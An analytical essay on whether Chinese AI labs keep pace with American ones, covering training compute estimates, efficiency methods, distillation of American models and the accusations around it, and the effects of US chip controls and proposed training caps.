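DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, so most of R1's training compute is the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 resembled. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed.

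Even if the tenfold difference is real, it doesn't mean DeepSeek is ten times as efficient as OpenAI. R1 was close to o1 only on some benchmarks. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and methods improved everywhere in the meantime. An OpenAI model trained in late 2024 would be the right comparison, but nobody outside the company knows what one would have cost to train.

The famous $5.6 million figure is the cost of training DeepSeek's V3, not R1. It covers 2.8 million GPU hours at a rental price of $2 an hour, and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips. In September 2026, three US security agencies alleged that DeepSeek had been able to understate the figure by training on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.

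### The models of 2026

Since V3, the labs have used their savings to train bigger models, and the totals have grown faster than the active parameters.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
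| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's total. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens or chips it used for K3. If it used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, K3's pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

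Moonshot puts K3's "scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times K2's, which means K2's recipe would need about 2.5 times as much compute to reach a given level of performance. That figure combines changes to the design, the training methods and the data, and Moonshot's launch post does not break it down. Earlier experiments measured the saving from one component, which Moonshot calls Attention Residuals. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the contributions of early layers. Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier blocks of layers, and a model built this way needed 20% less training compute to match an ordinary one.

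K3's MoE layers are also sparser than before, with 16 of 896 experts active. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot improved on DeepSeek's way of spreading work evenly across experts. DeepSeek-V3 adjusts the balance in fixed steps and lags when the load changes, whereas Moonshot calculates the adjustment directly from the distribution of the router's scores. Moonshot also had an early version of K3 do most of the work of speeding up the low-level programs that run on the chips. In a later demonstration, K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's sparse attention program by 55%.

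Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October without any new pre-training. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the model kept K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot used much more compute on post-training, especially on reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The score on Artificial Analysis's index, which had changed since July, rose from about 44 to 55 in 99 days. A lab with a strong base model can evidently still improve it a good deal without another large pre-training run. The amount of compute used for this post-training is unknown, and a training cap could count it too.

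Alibaba has disclosed less about its recent models. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists 22 billion active parameters for the largest Qwen3 model in the table. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion total parameters, three days after K3's launch. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes a model of that size and date as an MoE whose attention design was still undisclosed. An earlier model, Qwen3-Next, mixes linear and standard attention much as K3 does.

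A model trained efficiently can still be expensive to use. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute for American models. K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3, but still 16 times the off-peak price of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. After K3's launch, Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers because it was short of compute.

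### Whether scarcity makes labs more inventive

Chan told the committee that efficiency is more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, while American labs had at first kept an inefficient technique and just used more compute.

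A plausible explanation, suggested by Epoch AI, is that labs short of compute have more reason to try risky designs that might save a lot of it, while a failed experiment at the scale of an American frontier run costs many times more. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both taken risks by making several changes at once in expensive runs. For V4, DeepSeek changed the attention, the optimizer and the connections that carry information from layer to layer. It split this flow into several parallel streams and constrained how they mix so that the signal could not grow out of control. Moonshot changed its attention and its layer connections in a model almost three times the size of K2.

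Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that labs short of compute innovate faster. Finding out whether an idea still works at scale takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the smaller Chinese developers, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Some innovations, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger runs. American labs also pay more, with a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earning about twice as much as one at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

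Publishing also lets other labs use the same methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026), unrelated to Moonshot's K2, describes two MoE models that follow DeepSeek's design, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with the same three-to-one mix of attention layers as K3. American companies can read the same papers. Epoch AI points out that if both sides make the same saving, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

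The hardest objection to answer is that American labs may already have equally good methods but not publish them. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, is an MoE that stores its experts in about 4 bits per parameter. DeepSeek's V4 also uses a detail of attention for which DeepSeek cites OpenAI. So in the one recent case where OpenAI showed its design, it was using several techniques that Chinese labs are known for. Chan also says that American labs and chipmakers are working towards 4-bit formats.

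Showing that Chinese labs have a real lead in efficiency would require the training compute of Chinese and American models that are equally capable and came out at about the same time. DeepSeek publishes enough to estimate its training compute, but the leading American companies don't publish parameter or token counts for their closed models. Prices are a poor substitute because they include profit margins and sometimes subsidies. It would be better still to train small models with each side's recipe on the same data at several compute budgets, and see which recipe needs less compute to reach the same performance as the budget grows. American labs can already run half of this experiment in private, using DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers.

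Chinese labs clearly disclose more than American labs, but it is not yet clear that their methods are better. This affects how much they would gain from Plan A's rule that frontier companies publish their algorithms. They would gain a good deal if American labs are keeping better methods secret, but little if Chinese labs are already ahead in efficiency.

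## Learning from American models

Chinese labs may keep up with fewer chips because their engineering is efficient. American officials prefer another explanation, that the labs train their models on the answers of American ones. Both can be true, but a lab that depends on training on a stronger model's answers would find it harder to keep up its pace if the American frontier were frozen.

### How one model learns from another's answers

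A lab that wants to distil a closed model starts by collecting prompts, perhaps a million programming tasks or science questions. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The lab discards answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, but developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards the student is more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

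Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. To continue the words "The capital of France is", a model gives every token it knows a probability, perhaps 90% for "Paris" and 3% for "located". In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match all these probabilities, whereas text shows it only the word the teacher picked. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a company can use the probabilities, or even the values inside the network, when it distils its own models or open ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that customers of a closed model get only text. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the article and worked on the American open model Olmo 3, doubts that Chinese labs gain as much from distillation as their accusers think.

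The teacher's reasoning is the most useful text for training the student, because it shows how to get to an answer. American companies therefore hide most of it and give customers the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. Google at first displayed the reasoning of its Gemini models and then stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Much of the recent dispute is about attempts to recover the hidden reasoning.

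A stronger model can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers, which must then be scored. A program can check a sum but not a market analysis, so a lab may give the teacher model a list of criteria and have it score the answers. The student learns from these scores rather than by imitating the teacher's text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that this had much effect. There were few samples, graders are unreliable, and Lambert thinks no Chinese lab could afford to use a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 throughout a training run.

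### Why the student still needs its own training

Distillation uses far less text than pre-training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset for teaching models to reason, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek pre-trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion, about 8,000 times as many. A few billion tokens can be enough for distillation because the examples mainly show the student model how to approach a problem. They would achieve very little if it hadn't already learned language, facts and code in pre-training.

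The teacher model also cannot do the student's reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, according to Interconnects. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions is useful just before reinforcement learning. A student that would otherwise fail every attempt at a problem, and so learn nothing from it, may then succeed once or twice in ten attempts, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on.

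Labs can do without even this head start. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, notes that DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, with no examples of reasoning to start from. This worked, although it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly. A lab could also have the student model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune it on the correct attempts, which would take some extra compute.

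Distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it has no training material of its own. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect physics problems, get solutions from a frontier model and fine-tune on them. It would still have to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning before its model came close to the performance of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

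### How much compute it saves

The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek, which in January 2025 fine-tuned several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on material from R1. The table gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students; MATH, a benchmark of somewhat easier problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
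|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model's scores were 87% to 97% of R1's. The smallest did well on MATH, but its 34% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A small model seems to learn how to work through familiar kinds of problems more easily than it learns knowledge.

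Epoch AI compared distilled models with ordinary models that had the same scores. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold for GPQA and a hundredfold or more for MATH. Epoch distrusts both figures because they are so far apart, and looks for distilled models that perform well across many subjects. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it can account for at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the full model only 56% of the time, but the mini models are often much worse on tests that depend on recalling facts.

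Epoch infers from this, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation lets a lab reach broadly the same capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Epoch would be surprised if a student model could match a teacher model a hundred times its size across the full range of tasks. A lab that cares about only one narrow skill can save much more compute.

Even the weak guess may be too high for a frontier-scale Chinese model. R1's developers had full access to its reasoning, while a Chinese lab distilling Claude or GPT has access to less of the model's reasoning. Most of these student models were also much smaller than their teachers, whereas Kimi K3 is very large, and Moonshot had to pay for its pre-training regardless of what it learned from others.

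Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested closed models as teachers in *The Distillation Game*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on worked solutions from three commercial models and, for comparison, on questions paired with answers without working. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
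| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the school problems, training on the solutions raised the student's score enormously. But the starting score was suspiciously low, so part of the gain may come from the student learning to give its answers in the expected form. On the harder problems, the best teacher's solutions raised the score only five points more than bare answers did, and Gemini's raised it less than one point more. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so hiding the full reasoning only partly prevents other labs from training on what a model produces.

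The paper's main question is whether a provider can spoil its model's text for students while keeping it useful for customers. One defence, called antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher away from the wordings that would teach a student most. In a test on GSM8K with a small open model as the teacher, it brought the student's score down from about 57% to 34%. But that student treated every example alike. Allouah and colleagues then let the student give each example a weight

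w ∝ exp(η × v),

where v estimates how much training on the example would improve results on other problems, and η sets how choosy the student is. With these weights it scored 52%. The defence had cost it only about five points, while the teacher lost five points of its own accuracy and took almost three times as long to write.

Their own cheaper defence blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weak model:

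released probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−λ) × (weak model's probability)^λ.

The larger λ is, the more the teacher avoids text the weak model would find unlikely. This method took 1.6 times as long as normal generation, and the selective student still scored 49%. A real lab could do better than this student because it could also choose its prompts and ask again. Providers may therefore get more protection from controlling who uses their best models than from altering the text.

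### Who gains more from each shortcut

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the source of the estimate above, examines whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Anthropic, for instance, spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The paper considers three ways the smaller lab can compensate: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying their methods, or learning from their models.

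Epoch asks whether faster invention, copying and distillation each help the follower more than the leader, since a saving that both make doesn't change the gap. Faster invention doesn't, because Epoch expects the richer labs to be at least as inventive. Copying doesn't clearly favour the follower either, since the leaders can copy too. Only distillation clearly does, because the follower can buy answers from a model better than its own.

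American companies also benefit from distillation. They distil their own large models into smaller ones and, according to Interconnects, keep some models in-house just to generate training data. Claude Sonnet was once better than the released version of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus checkpoints into it so well. American labs further from the frontier also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. It could do so lawfully because Kimi's weights are open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid such use of their models.

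Epoch concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall, although a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might change that. This fits the steady lag of recent years. To stay six or eight months behind, a Chinese lab only has to match what American labs could do six or eight months ago, which takes a smaller gain in efficiency than matching what they can do today.

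Copying and distillation bring a lab closer to the leader, but to overtake it, the lab would need new methods of its own or more compute. Catching up could still be a step towards overtaking, because a lab that has drawn level needs only one good idea that its rival lacks.

### Copying the methods

Spillover is the spread of methods from lab to lab without using a model's outputs. It happens through papers, gossip, staff who change jobs, and researchers who work out from scraps of public information how a rival did something. Sometimes the most valuable information is that something can be done at all, because a lab that knows this can put its compute into one promising idea instead of spreading it over twenty.

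Reasoning models are the clearest case. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and published few details of its training. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model by November and R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks. These figures slightly understate how far the followers were behind, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of obtaining o1's hidden reasoning and using it for R1, so DeepSeek may have distilled o1 as well as reconstructing its method.

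A case from biology doesn't have this problem. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, astonished the field in late 2020, when outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Working from that outline, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months and released it the day DeepMind published its paper. Epoch's rough estimate is that the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

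Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a model with it. Epoch assumes this takes about three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend heavily on experiments despite spillover. Epoch cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar firms raised a company's market value by 2–3%. Market value is a poor measure of capability, but the figure is not evidence that spillover can replace nine tenths of a lab's compute.

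Researchers moving between the two countries probably help the United States more than China, because, according to Epoch, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some knowledge leaves the United States illegally. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Published papers also transfer more knowledge from China to the United States than in the other direction. Reconstruction and distillation are therefore the main routes by which American advances reach Chinese labs.

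### The accusations and the replies

Distillation is a normal technique, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models for their own use (CNAS, 2026). The accusations concern labs that use a competitor's model without permission to build a rival. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and says Chinese labs reached it through resellers and large numbers of fraudulent accounts. It made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and accused Alibaba in June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October, gives the later figures.

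| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Programming, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks |

Anthropic says it identified the first three labs through technical records of the accounts, in some cases down to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests the company wanted to learn from the latest model.

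The exchanges would have helped some labs much more than others. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are barely enough for an experiment. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 used about 20 billion, so this is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. On the same assumption, Alibaba would have collected roughly 290 to 720 billion. The exchange counts all come from the accuser, and nobody outside the labs knows how much of the text ended up in a model.

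Anthropic also has a stake in the question. It supports export controls, and argues that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed are overlooking distillation. That is a reason to be cautious about its further claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

In April 2026 the White House made the same charge against China as a whole, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. US officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, among other models, for Kimi K3.

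A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Fable had first come out in June, 37 days before K3, but that is still very little time to collect data from a model and build it into a new one. Lambert agrees that Fable probably had no effect on K3. But Xian's reply doesn't cover the older Claude models, which Moonshot had had many months to learn from. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

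OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models rather than breaking into a database. By the end of September OpenAI had linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence. Work published in August by eight researchers from seven institutions gave the suspicion some independent support, suggesting that Moonshot might have found a way to obtain such reasoning from American models. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that their paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

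If OpenAI's dates are right, this campaign started too late to have contributed much to K3, which came out the same month. It could have helped with the post-training that turned K3 into October's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but nobody has shown that it did.

The broadest accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of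 how the companies develop models. Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and credited the country's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance".

Chinese labs almost certainly distil American models on a large scale. Several companies and agencies report it, and Lambert, who thinks the effects are modest, takes it for granted. The "critical core" claim is much stronger, and counting exchanges or tokens can't establish it.

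### The case that distillation explains little

Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs, and sees nothing special in Chinese labs doing the same. American labs pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs get similar material from American models because that is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. If they lost access, they could hire experts in China. Distillation does little to help with the hard parts of modern training, which are building varied practice tasks, making the automatic checks reliable, and keeping the model from exploiting flaws in them.

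Lambert adds that the benefit is probably shrinking. When post-training was mostly imitation, much of the improvement came from a stronger model's good examples. Labs now get a larger share of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The strongest model also often isn't the best teacher. Developers of open training recipes have had trouble switching to newer and stronger teachers, and the student sometimes learns more from a smaller model's examples. As open models improve, Chinese labs can also learn from one another's models, which no American company can prevent.

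In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil*, the investor Kevin Xu predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for Chinese labs. He expects it to be worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own data.

These arguments are convincing that Chinese labs could manage without distillation, but they give less evidence of how quickly. Experts have to be found and paid, and a model that learns from its own attempts needs more compute, which Chinese labs lack. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because a lab that has money but can't buy chips can pay for text generated on American ones. Without that text, the lab would have to use some of its own chips to replace it. It is also hard to see why Alibaba's people would have gone to the trouble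 of 28.8 million exchanges if distillation were of little use to them.

### How many months it is worth

There is no accepted estimate of how much longer the Chinese lag would be without distillation. Lambert, writing in February, didn't expect the effect to be easy to measure in months. Benchmark scores don't help, because they rise in the same way whether a lab's gains come from its own ideas or from distillation. SCSP acknowledges this, even though it is alarmed about distillation.

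The evidence is consistent with very different estimates of how much time distillation saves. If the compute needed to match a given capability falls threefold each year, a lab that cuts its compute needs threefold through distillation is about a year ahead of where it would otherwise be. But if distillation mainly replaces the opening stage of post-training, as Lambert and Beren describe it, doing without it might delay a lab by only a few weeks or months. For the largest Chinese models the shorter delay seems more likely, because the evidence for several-fold compute savings comes mostly from small student models, and a lab like Moonshot already does its own pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning. For a small lab, or one entering a new field, the delay could be longer.

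An experiment could settle much of this. A lab would post-train the same pre-trained model twice, once with text generated by American models and once without, and measure how much more time and compute the second version needed to reach the same scores on private tests. Moonshot or Alibaba could easily do this, but neither has much reason to publish the result. An American lab could also run the experiment by post-training an open Chinese model with and without text from its own model.

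## The compute each side has, and where a training cap would bind

Without American models to learn from, a Chinese lab would have to generate more of its training material on its own chips, which are its scarcest resource. A training cap could help by stopping American companies from using their extra chips to train bigger models. How much it would help depends on whether the cap is above or below the largest models each side has already trained.

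### Budgets and chips

When Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose what they spend on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with an estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and training | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
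| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI thus spent 14 times as much as the other two together, and American budgets have grown a lot since. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025, including compute, were about $9.7 billion.

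Z.ai and MiniMax are small companies, so they make the Chinese side look poorer than it is. China's big internet platforms have much more money, but analysts quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* put their combined capital spending in 2025 at about $57 billion, about a seventh of the roughly $400 billion for the largest, mainly American, cloud companies.

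Researchers convert different chips to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of these, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies need, and a separate estimate based on chip supply is almost the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data on known owners and attributes only 1.12 million to China, out of 20.2 million worldwide. Even on the higher figure, OpenAI alone was using more than half as much computing power as all of China.

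The gap between single sites is larger still. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei's own chips and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese chip production could narrow the gap in the long run, but probably not soon. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as it can get at home.

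It is less clear whether the gap has been growing. Epoch AI's essay on labs with little compute guesses that the overall ratio has been fairly stable, which would help explain the steady lag in capability. It also considers the gap unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

### Renting chips abroad

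Chinese labs do much of their work on chips they don't own. MiniMax has no training clusters, according to its prospectus, as reported in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. Some of the rented chips are in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips they can hardly buy at home, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*.

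Moonshot did the same. Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing its Kimi K3 model, according to a report by The Information cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, is supposed to be much larger, and in July the company was looking for more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to train it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

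Nobody has a good figure for how much compute China rents in total. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but they don't publish their rentals to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is eight times the size of Horinger. The upper bound exceeds what the five leading American labs were using at the end of 2025, which seems implausible given how short of chips Chinese labs say they are.

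All this was legal. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to import an advanced chip but not to remotely use one in Malaysia.

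### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced a rule in mid-November to stop companies from getting round the chip controls in this way, and it took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. A Chinese company can't avoid this by using a foreign subsidiary, because the rule is based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

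The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Cornelißen equates this to about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres networked to share work are counted together. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

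A rough calculation shows how tight the threshold is. DeepSeek got about 330 trillion operations per second out of each chip when it trained V3. At that rate, 750 H100s would take:

- five months to repeat V3's pre-training (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP)
- fifteen months for DeepSeek V4 Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴)
- two and a half years for Kimi K3, if it took about 2 × 10²⁵.

A lab could still rent compute from several unconnected providers, staying below the threshold with each, and use it for experiments. It could hardly train a frontier model that way, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly.

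Moonshot responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November market price of about $7 an hour for a recent Blackwell chip, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 of them for a year, several times what the rule allows without a licence.

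A week after the rule took effect, people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai told Reuters that it could delay new models from both companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely, in which case Kimi K4 would come out around the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

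These are anonymous accounts of what companies fear, and the one about Moonshot depends on a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. The Z.ai delay began before the rule. One of the sources blamed it partly on better American safeguards against distillation, which is some of the most direct evidence so far that distillation saves Chinese labs time. But the safeguards would explain only part of a delay of a month or two, which fits the view that the saving is modest. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times the size.

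The reports affect any forecast of when Chinese labs would catch up. Scaling01's estimate of when they would match Mythos Preview assumes that they keep up their past pace. If Moonshot needs twice as long for each model, and each model improves on the last by no more than before, its pace halves. An agreement that froze the frontier but left the November rule in place would give Chinese labs a fixed target but fewer chips to reach it with.

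### Known training runs and proposed ceilings

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numerical limits from proposals for international agreements. Besides Scher and colleagues' draft, three would forbid training above a specific figure: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

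| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Post-training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Processing speed forbidden above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
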